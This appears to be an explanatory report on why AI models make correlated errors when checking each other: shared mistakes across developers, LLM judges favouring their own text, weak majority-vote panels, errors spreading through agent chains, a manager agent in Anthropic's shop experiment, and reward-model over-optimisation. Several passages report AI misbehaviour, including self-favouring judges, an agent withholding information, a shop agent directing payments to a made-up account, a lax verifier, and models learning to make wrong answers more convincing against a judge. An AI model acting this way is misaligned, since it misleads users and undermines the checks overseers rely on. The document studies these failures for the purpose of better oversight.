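Models from the same company agreed more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on Helm after Kim and colleagues controlled for other factors. On Helm, agreement also rose by about 5.5 points for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy, and by more if both models were accurate. The most unusual pair was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, which gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Neither company has publicly stated any direct relationship between the models, so someone choosing a checker by brand would have assumed they were independent.

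Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as judges, which marked an answer as correct if it matched their own. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the judge gets 80 right and the author 60, with both right on 55 and both wrong on 15. If they pick the same wrong option on 60% of those 15, their answers match on 55 + 9 = 64 questions, and the judge overstates the author's accuracy by 4 points. The judge passes 9 of the author's 40 wrong answers, a miss rate of 22.5%. If the two models' errors were independent and spread evenly over three wrong options, the miss rate would be 6.7%.

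If the two models swap roles, their answers still match on 64% of the questions, so the weaker judge understates the better model's accuracy by 16 points. The judges on Helm made both errors. They inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, particularly those from their own company, and marked down the more accurate ones.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each picked a model at random to rank the same applicants, then interviewed their top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) would have got none. Some of the excluded applicants may have been unsuitable, so the result doesn't measure shared error alone, but it shows that a second model's opinion may do little to help someone the first has rejected.

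### A similarity score that allows for accuracy

Two models with 90% accuracy agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues built a three-step measure that corrects for this, called CAPA (Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement).

The first quantity is the observed agreement, c_obs, which is how often the two models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For each question, the chance of agreement is the product of the two models' probabilities for the same option, summed over all options. c_obs is the average of this chance over all questions.

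Next comes the agreement expected by chance. If a₁ and a₂ are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option, and each question has n options, then

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1)

The second term assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. Finally,

CAPA = (c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp)

Suppose both models give the correct one of four options an average probability of 0.8. Chance agreement is then 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.74, CAPA is 0.25, which means the models achieve a quarter of the possible agreement beyond chance. Unlike CAPA, an older measure called error consistency counts two models as agreeing whenever both are wrong, even if they give different wrong answers. CAPA also treats a model split 49 to 51 between two options as very similar to one split 51 to 49, although their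 top answers differ.

Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge whether the free-text answers of 39 models were right or wrong, without a reference answer. They measured similarity between models on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Models similar to a strong judge also tend to be accurate, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The correlation remained, at between 0.35 and 0.65 depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the small Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

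They compare this to recruiters who favour candidates like themselves. The comparison may go beyond the data, because a judge that approves any answer it would have given itself would produce the same pattern without favouring any model. Either way, replacing the author model with another judge doesn't solve the problem if the two models tend to give similar answers.

It may also be getting harder to find a replacement checker that makes different mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured how similar each was to models from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more similar among the more accurate models. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. Models built on Mamba, an alternative to the usual network design, may not add enough diversity to change the trend. But all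 130 models date from early 2025 or before, and comparing models of different ability at one time can't show whether the leading models of late 2026 are more alike than their predecessors.

The same study found that similarity also limits what one model can learn from another. In "weak-to-strong" training, a small model labels data and a larger one learns from the labels. Goel and colleagues tried this with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks:

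| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Larger model before training | 75.1% |
| Small model that supplied the labels | 79.2% |
| Larger model after training on those labels | 82.5% |
| Larger model after training on correct labels | 86.3% |

The student did better than its teacher, and it gained more on tasks where the two were initially less similar (r = −0.85). Much of this correlation came from differences in the accuracy gap between teacher and student, and controlling for that gap weakened it to −0.35, which is still unlikely to be chance. A student can learn more from a teacher that makes different mistakes. On test questions that the teacher got right and a student trained on correct labels got wrong, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 42.2% of the time. All of these results are correlations, and Goel and colleagues point out that testing cause and effect would require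 a way to make a model less similar without making it worse.

### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Different models can give similar answers even when a request leaves more room for variety than a multiple-choice test. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 models for things with no single right answer, such as mottos, product descriptions and metaphors. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between two models' answers to the same request ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Some answers were identical word for word. For example, two versions of Alibaba's Qwen both proposed the motto "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

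A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reanalysed part of the data and found the baseline too low. The baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, about 0.11, so almost any two answers to the same request look alike by comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the original analysis's threshold for repetition. Pairs in the original analysis still exceeded it two to three times as often, so some sameness remains. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated answers as a reference for the scale rather than a matched baseline.

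Neither study compares the models with people answering the same requests. In the original data, 90.2% of the metaphors for time involved a river, but people have also compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but did not use the submissions, because they suspected that a language model had written most of them. Wenger and Kenett did compare models with people on creative tasks in 2025 and, according to Kim and colleagues, found that models' answers resemble each other much more than people's do.

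All this is weaker evidence about checking than the leaderboards are, because a worn metaphor isn't an error. A second experiment in *Artificial Hivemind* is more relevant. In it, 25 people rated each of several hundred answers. Scores from judges and reward models matched the average human rating less well when people disagreed about an answer, or when the answers were of similar quality. A judge's confident preference between two decent answers is therefore weak evidence of which one users would like.

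### Whether judges prefer their own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) define self-preference as a judge scoring its own output above others' when human annotators consider them equally good. They found that the better a model could identify its own text, the more it favoured that text.

A forum post about the paper, also called *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, describes how something similar could arise without recognition. If one copy of a model answers a subjective multiple-choice question and another copy marks the answer, the second has to answer the question too, and will often reach the same result. It would approve its twin's answers more often than a stranger's even if it had no idea who wrote them. (So would a person who marked their own test a month later.)

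Self-preference could matter a lot outside the laboratory. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that models used to screen job applications preferred résumés they had written to equivalent ones written by people. The preference persisted after the researchers controlled for content quality, and was stronger in larger models. An applicant who used the same model as the employer would have an advantage unrelated to the job.

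A judge may also favour text labelled with its own name. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that four widely used models associated positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives. The effect vanished in the developer interface, where models often don't know which model they are, and models favoured whichever identity the researchers gave them. The study tested associations with names rather than judgements of text quality, but it is a good reason to remove model names from anything a judge sees.

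A judge may prefer its own text because the text is better, or it may do so even when the text is worse. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) separates the two cases. Suppose a judge's own answer is better than a rival's in 70% of comparisons, and the judge picks its own answer in 95% of those and in 40% of the comparisons where its answer is worse. It then picks its own answer in 78.5% of all comparisons. Most of those choices are correct, and it wrongly picks its own answer in only 12% of all comparisons (0.3 × 0.4).

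Even that 12% need not be self-preference. A judge that got a question wrong is likely to be confused about it, so it might pick any wrong answer. Roytburg and colleagues therefore replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and kept the correct alternative. Some of their results, with the third column worked out by subtraction, are:

| Judge and task | Picked its own inferior answer | Picked another model's inferior answer | Number of questions |
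|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, general knowledge | 65% | 42% | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, general knowledge | 62% | 43% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 36% | 35% | 145 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49% | 67% | 59 |

Over 37,448 comparisons, the control explained an average of 89.6% of what earlier methods would have counted as self-preference. In a repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 favoured other models' weaker summaries over its own. But the larger Llama and Qwen models still clearly preferred their own answers on general knowledge. Asking judges to reason first didn't reliably reduce this preference, and strengthened it in some Qwen models.

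Roytburg and colleagues got similar, though less precise, results when they used only rival answers that made the same mistake as the judge. This suggests that the remaining preference isn't explained by a misconception that appears in the judge's own wrong answer but may not appear in another model's. However, the samples for the largest models are small, and the models are old.

When Llama 3.3 70B judges another model's answers instead of its own, it still picks the wrong one 42% of the time on questions that it can't answer (third column of the table). Avoiding self-judgment is worthwhile, but most of the errors remain.

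Self-preference may also depend on the task. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (Guey and Bougault, June 2026) tested whether models resist corrections to their own drafts. The drafts had broken simple instructions, such as writing in capital letters or including a certain word, and a program confirmed that each proposed edit fixed the fault and broke no other instruction. The model that wrote the draft rejected 15.3% of these edits, while a different model that saw the draft in a new conversation rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so there is no sign that models defend their own drafts.

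The test covered 85 drafts from four mid-range models, and Guey and Bougault say they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. The comparison models rejected between 9% and 44% of the edits, while the four author models each rejected about 15%. The task was also easier than most reviewing. A model that accepts a correction it is shown might still miss the fault on its own, and no program can decide who is right on matters of style or argument.

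### Nine judges and about two votes

Many developers who doubt a single judge take a majority vote among several. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is right more often than not, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Kohli tested majority voting with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli counted the most common human label as correct.

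Here φ measures whether two judges err on the same items. It averaged 0.391 over the 36 pairs. To convert this into a number of votes, record each judge's verdict on an item as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, and suppose that every judge has the same variance σ² and every pair the same correlation φ. The average of k verdicts then has the variance

(kσ² + k(k − 1)φσ²)/k² = σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k

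With n independent judges, it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of votes, a formula that the statistician Leslie Kish developed for surveys:

n = k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges. Five judges with the same average correlation are equivalent to 1.95, and adding more judges cannot raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

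The nine judges all agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. If their errors had been independent, a unanimous verdict would have been wrong only about once in 5,000 items, and all nine judges would have been wrong on fewer than one item. They were all wrong on 51. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, since the panel was right on only 63.1% of the items on which the judges disagreed. But if a developer released every unanimously approved answer without further checks, about one in eleven would be wrong on similar material.

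Kohli repeated the test on three other sets. SNLI poses the same kind of question, AlphaNLI asks for the more plausible of two hypotheses, and RewardBench asks which of two answers is better. The last column shows what the majority would have achieved if the judges had made their errors independently:

| Test | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
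| MNLI (the first test) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli could identify that judge only by using the correct answers. Someone without those answers might pick a poor judge, and earlier work found that panels beat the average judge. A panel therefore offers some protection against a bad choice, though testing the judges on a few hundred items with known answers would offer more.

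Giving some judges more weight than others didn't help much. Kohli tried weighting them by accuracy, and also tried Dawid–Skene, which estimates each judge's error pattern from the votes alone. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. A third method, which weights judges by how their errors correlate, closed 21% on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI. No weighting can recover the right answer on an item that all the judges get wrong in the same way. Removing a judge sometimes worked better. The panel's accuracy on MNLI rose by 1.3 points without Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o.

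Choosing judges from different companies made little difference. Pairs from the same family averaged a φ of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined two families, and Claude and Gemini had the highest φ at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the effective number of votes fell to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered it, to 1.94.

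### How far to trust the two votes

The items are an unusual choice for measuring errors, because many have no clear answer. If people split 45 to 40 on a sentence, a judge that picks the label with 40 has hardly made a mistake. On items where all nine judges were wrong, about half of their wrong labels were "contradiction", although people gave this label to only 16.5% of all items. The models may have used a broader definition of "contradiction" than the human annotators did. If so, this one difference was counted as dozens of shared errors.

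Ambiguity doesn't explain the whole result, though. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes, and on RewardBench, where the correct answers aren't set by polling people, it had 1.99. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors among items with similar levels of human disagreement. This preserved the effect of ambiguity but removed any other link between the judges, and the average φ fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what models find hard, so shared difficulty may explain more of the result than this test suggests.

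People share errors too. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten human annotators provides 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes on the three sentence tests, which corresponds to a φ of roughly 0.08 to 0.16. This makes people about twice as independent as the models, but the comparison favours them somewhat because the same group of people also defined the correct answers. The panel is also hypothetical, because Kohli drew its votes from the pooled labels instead of following ten actual people.

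Another limitation is that the judges had nothing to consult. Two checkers that can open the source document or run the code may share far fewer errors, because part of each verdict then comes from outside the model. A φ measured on sentence pairs can't be applied to that kind of check.

Most of the nine models are also more than a year old. If mistakes continue to converge as models improve, their successors will have a higher φ but lower error rates, and the joint miss rate depends on both. With an error rate and a miss rate of 10% and a φ of 0.39, 4.5% of all answers are wrong and pass. If both rates fall to 2% while φ rises to 0.6, that share falls to 1.2%, but the checker would miss 61% of the author's errors instead of 45%.

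## How errors travel through a chain of models

The judges in a panel all look at the same answer, but in a chain of agents, each model works from what the previous one wrote. An error can therefore get past a checker that shares none of the earlier model's misconceptions. The false figure for Boeing's costs got through because the reviewer never saw the filings. Singh and Pawar planted hundreds of such errors in their four-agent chain and measured how many they could still find after each step.

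### One false figure through four agents

The experiment used 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings with known answers. After the first agent, the researcher, extracted its figures, a program altered two or three of them per question, 346 in all. It moved dollar amounts up or down by 15% to 40%, and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points. The analyst, writer and reviewer agents then worked from the altered figures.

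Two checkers examined each agent's output. One was GPT-4o, which looked for suspicious claims without access to the filings. The other was an ordinary program that compared the numbers with the correct answers, the relevant passages of the filings and the researcher's output from before the tampering.

| Output of | Found by GPT-4o | Found by number matching | Found by at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
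| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Most of the loss occurs at the first two handovers, where the error changes form. Suppose a company has revenue of $70 billion and costs of $63.1 billion, which leaves a gross profit of $6.9 billion. If the researcher gives the costs as $71.2 billion, the analyst reports a loss of $1.2 billion. That number isn't in the filing, so a checker has to reconstruct the calculation to find the mistake. The writer may then describe "severe cost pressures" without giving a number. The reviewer changes little, so little is lost at the last handover.

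Between them, the two checkers failed to find 23.7% of the 346 planted errors in the final output. Some of these errors may no longer have been there, because the rates count an altered number that the writer left out as undetected. In a later run without any checks, only 60.7% of the false numbers still appeared in the final report. Even when a false number drops out, the analyst may already have drawn a wrong conclusion from it.

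### Multiplying the escape probabilities

For that later run, Singh and Pawar used Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents. In one version, they put a number-matching program, which they call a gate, at each of the three handovers. When a gate found a wrong number, it attached a correction for the next agent. The gates caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors. The remainders are the "escape probabilities", and the predicted share of errors that survive the whole chain is their product:

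0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

The measured share was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to differences in number format and rounding, but their figures suggest a problem with the formula itself. Each factor should be the share of errors reaching a gate that get past it, but the published rates are shares of all 346 errors. Only 24.6% of the errors reached the last gate. It caught 10.7% of the original errors, which is roughly 43% of those that reached it. Missing more than half of them is poor, but much better than missing 89%.

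The gates also tended to catch the same errors. If their misses had been independent, the three gates together would have caught 89.4% of the errors. They caught only 76.9%, 1.5 points more than the first gate caught alone. This overlap is to be expected, since all three gates ran the same program against the same reference data.

### Checking early and checking well

Singh and Pawar compared the three gates with a single check at the end and with no check:

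| | No check | Check at the end | Check at every handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| False numbers that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports without any of them | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

They conclude that the timing of a developer's checks matters more than the method. But the end check could only report errors, not correct them, so errors were bound to survive at close to the same rate as with no check. The gates differed from the end check both in position and in being able to pass on corrections.

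A fairer test would let the end check insert the right figure or send the report back. In the first experiment, number matching still found 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's output, so an end check that corrected everything it found would leave at most about a third of them. The comparison with 16.2% is rough because that experiment used different agents. Early checking would probably still work better, but by much less than the table shows.

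The method also mattered. On the researcher's output, number matching found 91.9% of the errors and GPT-4o found 72.0%. Other models in the same role found between 51.4% (Llama 3 70B) and 87.0% (Qwen3.5). Qwen3.5 found 98% of the altered percentages but only 86% of the altered dollar amounts, because a cost figure that is too high by a fifth can still look plausible. Singh and Pawar don't report how often these judges flagged correct figures, so some of the difference between models may only reflect how readily they flagged any figure.

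The gates raised one false alarm in 266 interventions, but they had reference data for the exact figures they were checking. In ordinary use, a gate would have to find the right line and year in the filing itself. A real extraction error is often a correct number from the wrong year, which a simple number matcher might accept because it appears in the filing. The errors in the test were all artificial, and the agents were small models that are now old. The Boeing example, at 12.8% too high, is also outside the stated range for altered dollar amounts.

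In 87 of the 266 interventions, the gate removed the false figure but the next agent failed to use the correct one, which left a gap in the report. The judge that scored quality could assess only whether the report was consistent, so it gave a higher score to a fluent report based on a false number than to one with a missing number. A developer who relied on these scores would have wrongly removed the gates.

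### Chains that remove errors

A chain can also reduce hallucination, as Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues found in *Hallucination Cascade* (2026). They ran 500 chains of two or three models on ten general topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They split every response into claims and scored each for hallucination from 0 to 1, based on its similarity to reference facts and a language model's judgment. In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first model to 0.272 for the last.

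They also traced individual claims from one agent to the next. The later agent corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, left 21.3% unchanged, made 7.3% worse and deleted 11.4%. In 3.8% of cases it "overcorrected", distorting or removing a claim that had been true.

The set-up gave agents a much better chance of correcting errors than Singh and Pawar's did, because every agent received the original question and all the earlier answers, and could use its own knowledge of photosynthesis.

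The size of the improvement is doubtful, however. In the main experiment, GPT-5.3's average score is identical to the average for the first position, and Llama 3 70B's is identical to the average for the third, so GPT-5.3 apparently always went first and Llama always last. The fall in the score may therefore partly reflect which model wrote the text. In runs with other orders, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it went last, compared with 0.42 when it went first, which suggests that some of the correction is real. Jamshidi and colleagues also describe chains of five and seven agents and tests with planted errors, but give no results for them.

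A lower hallucination score doesn't mean the answer is more accurate. Agreement with the reference facts fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, over the same three agents. One reason may be that a claim without a close match among the reference facts gets the worst possible score, so an agent can improve the score by deleting unusual details, even true ones. A single model with retrieved documents had a worse hallucination score (0.352) but higher accuracy (0.815).

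### How a group comes to agree on a falsehood

In a chain, an error can only move forward. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted an error in the first agent's instructions and tracked the share of agents that adopted it, which rose one step at a time in chain-shaped systems. In a group where everyone reads everyone else's messages, an agent may encounter the same false claim several times. Suppose that each agent repeating the claim persuades a given listener with probability b. If k agents repeat it, the listener adopts it with probability

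1 − (1 − b)ᵏ

With b = 0.2, that is 20% for one agent, 49% for three and 67% for five. If all five copied the claim from the same place, they provide no more evidence than one agent, but the listener sees five agents in agreement.

In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) tested six agents based on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max on 1,317 factual questions. The agents answered over five rounds and read their neighbours' answers between rounds. Without interference, the amplification factor (the hallucination rate in the last round divided by the rate in the first) was 0.94 in one table and 1.00 in another, so discussion alone didn't raise the hallucination rate.

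The factor rose to 1.28 when one agent planted false claims, and to 1.45 when the system's verifier was biased towards accepting false claims. However, the round-by-round figures for the biased verifier rise from 8.9% to 16.4%, which is a factor of 1.84. The tables give different sizes for the effect, but both show a biased verifier doing more damage than a dishonest agent. A verifier that misses many errors might have a similar effect without any attacker, because the other agents would treat its approval as evidence.

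The factor also depended on how the agents communicated. Under attack, it was 1.18 when agents were arranged in a ring, 1.37 when all of them could read each other's answers, and 1.45 when a few well-connected agents passed on most of the information. The share of hallucinated claims was higher in larger groups, at 15.7% with twelve agents compared with 9.4% with three. Checking claims against outside evidence was the most effective single defence. It cut the rate for six agents from 11.8% to 8.9%, and adding the other defences cut it to 7.2%.

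### Teams compared with a single agent

The experiments described so far follow errors inside a system, but a developer also needs to know whether the whole system does better than one agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five arrangements on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web research and programming. The study used nine models, up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave every arrangement the same computing budget.

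In the independent arrangement, the agents work separately and a program joins their outputs without comparing them. In the decentralised one, they debate. A centralised team has a coordinator that assigns work and examines the results, and a hybrid team adds direct messages between the workers. The third column below follows from the success rates:

| Arrangement | Average success | Failures relative to one agent | "Error amplification" | Turns per task |
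|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 | 7.2 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 | 26.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 | 44.3 |

The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, from the logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. It doesn't mean that independent agents make 17 times as many mistakes. Independent teams failed about 18% more often than a single agent, and the other teams failed at about the same rate as a single agent. Once Kim, Gu and colleagues controlled for other properties of the teams, such as efficiency, the amplification measure had no significant effect of its own on success.

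Results also varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. In financial analysis, centralised teams succeeded 63.1% of the time and single agents 34.9%, because separate agents could study the news, the filings and the company's operations in parallel. In a planning task based on Minecraft, single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time and teams only 17.0% to 34.6%. Making a stone wall there takes three steps, but a team would assign one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and would use up its budget on messages. In general, extra agents rarely helped when a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Two of the six sets had only 20 tasks per test, so their results are imprecise.

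*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) identifies 14 types of failure in the logs of several popular multi-agent systems. They fall into three groups: poor specification of the task or roles, misalignment between agents, and faulty verification. Misalignment includes withholding information. In one case, an agent had the information that a login required a phone number as the username but did not pass it to the agent trying to log in.

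Verification failures made up a little over a fifth of the total. Some systems stopped too early, some did not check at all, and some checked the wrong thing. One team of agents wrote a chess program, and its reviewer checked that the code compiled but not whether the program followed the rules of chess. Adding another reviewer with the same instructions would not have helped. The fraction doesn't measure how many failures good checking could have prevented, because a reviewer might also have caught many of the specification errors.

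### How much debate adds to voting

Debate was one of the earliest proposals for getting models to correct each other. In Du and colleagues' *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023), several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. With three copies of ChatGPT and two rounds, accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 77% for a single answer to 85%. The accuracy of facts in short biographies rose from 66% to about 74%.

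A debate produces several answers, so its result should be compared with a vote among the same number of answers. Du and colleagues found that a majority vote reached 81% on the mathematics problems, which accounts for half of debate's gain. The other four points could be chance, since the test had only about 100 problems. In Huang and colleagues' larger test, described earlier, voting did better than debate when both used nine answers. Smit and colleagues, cited by Kim, Gu and colleagues, also found that debate does not reliably beat voting among one model's answers.

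*Debate or Vote* (2025), by Choi, Zhu and Li, attributes most of the gain to voting and offers a mathematical explanation. Suppose that three of five copies have the right answer, and that in each round every copy adopts the answer of a randomly chosen member of the group. On average, three copies will still be right after the round. If the debate continues until everyone agrees, the group settles on the right answer 60% of the time, whereas an immediate vote would always have been right. If only two of the five start with the right answer, the debate still reaches it 40% of the time, but this situation is less common when the model is usually right.

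This changes if correct arguments are more persuasive than wrong ones. When one copy points out a mistake in a line of algebra, the others can check it, so the share of right answers can rise. When the question is someone's birthday, there is no reasoning to check, and a copy can only state its answer confidently. Debate is therefore most promising for questions where a flaw is easy to verify once it has been pointed out, and anyone considering it should compare it with a vote that uses the same amount of compute.

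### A shopkeeper and its manager

In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Claudius chose products, set prices and dealt with customers by chat, and it lost money. Employees talked it into discounts, it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

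In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, Claudius ran on newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. It also had a manager, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash, which was meant to set targets and keep the business profitable. Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. But Claudius asked its manager for permission to treat customers leniently, and Seymour Cash approved such requests about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which offset part of the savings on discounts.

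Some of the requests were probably reasonable, so an approval rate of eight in nine doesn't prove that the manager was a bad checker. The checking failed more clearly when an employee suggested a contract to buy onions at a price fixed months in advance. Both agents responded enthusiastically, and another employee had to point out that a US law from 1958 bans onion futures. The two agents also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", much as the two copies of Claude Opus 4 had drifted into spiritual themes.

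The shop did become more successful, and it rarely had a losing week. Anthropic thought this may have happened in spite of the manager, and gave more credit to better tools and fixed procedures. Claudius could now see what each item had cost, so it was less likely to sell at a loss. It also had to look up prices and delivery dates before quoting them, which made prices higher and waits longer but its promises more realistic. A separate agent that designed and ordered merchandise was more useful than the manager, probably because it had a distinct job.

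Anthropic changed the models, tools and management during the same period, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Still, the cost records gave Claudius information it had lacked, while the manager was another copy of Claude whose information about the business came mostly from Claudius.

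## What happens when a model's verdicts become training data

When the manager agent in Anthropic's shop approved a refund it should have refused, the shop lost the price of one item. A developer who trained the next shopkeeper on the approved requests would have taught it to request more refunds that should be refused.

Developers mainly use a checker's verdicts to filter outputs for a training set or as rewards in reinforcement learning. Either way, the trained model produces more of whatever the checker wrongly favours. This can happen even if the checker works as its designers intended. For example, grading answers as either right or wrong rewards guesses.

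### What a filter lets into the training set

Suppose an author model is wrong 20% of the time and a filter keeps 95% of its correct outputs. Out of 1,000 outputs, the filter keeps 760 of the 800 correct ones. If it also keeps 30% of the wrong ones, 60 errors get in, and 60/820 = 7.3% of the training set is wrong. If the filter shares many of the author's errors and keeps 80% of the wrong outputs, 160 errors get in and 17.4% of the training set is wrong, only slightly less than the 20% with no filter.

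Each round of filtering multiplies the odds of an error (wrong outputs divided by correct ones) by

share of wrong outputs kept / share of correct outputs kept

This factor is 0.32 for the first filter and 0.84 for the second, so errors become rarer overall. But if a filter keeps a certain kind of error more often than correct answers, that error becomes more common with every round.

The filter's miss rate also changes. If the 200 wrong outputs include 100 of each of two kinds, and the first filter keeps 5% of one kind and 55% of the other, then 55 of the 60 errors in the training set are of the kind the filter is bad at catching. If the next model makes errors in the same proportions, the same filter will miss 51% of them instead of 30%, and a second round will leave 4.1% of the training set wrong instead of 2.4%. A miss rate measured before training is therefore likely to be too low afterwards.

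A student model doesn't have to copy every error in its training data. In Goel and colleagues' weak-to-strong experiment, the larger models became more accurate than the small ones that had labelled their data. The type of error also matters. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) reports that systematic false alarms tend to delay learning, while misses that a model can exploit may halt its progress or make training collapse. It also warns that a model trained against a judge without reference answers can learn to make wrong answers more convincing.

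### Scores that rise while quality falls

Over-optimisation of a reward model means that its scores keep rising after the true quality of the outputs has begun to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the scores from both the small and gold models.

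They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method, best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the software keeps the one with the highest score. To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the KL divergence, which shows how much the output probabilities differ from those of the original model. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score follows

d(α − βd) for best-of-n

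d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the reward model. The first term is the initial gain, and the second is the growing loss. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the results would be:

| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
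| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The small reward model's own score would keep rising down the table, because the best of 60,000 answers scores higher than the best of 150. Someone who saw only that score would have no reason to stop at 150. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

Part of the gap between the two scores comes from random error. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus noise, picking the highest score favours outputs whose noise happens to be high. When quality and noise vary equally and both follow a normal distribution, only half of each measured gain is real. True quality would still rise under those assumptions, but more slowly than the score. Because the gold score fell, the researchers concluded that the noise must have a different form or that something else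 contributed. One plausible cause is that a reward model is least reliable on unusual outputs, and optimisation produces more of them.

Larger reward models and more training data improved the gold score, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A common precaution, a penalty for moving away from the original model, had only the same effect as stopping training earlier, though this result may depend on the training settings.

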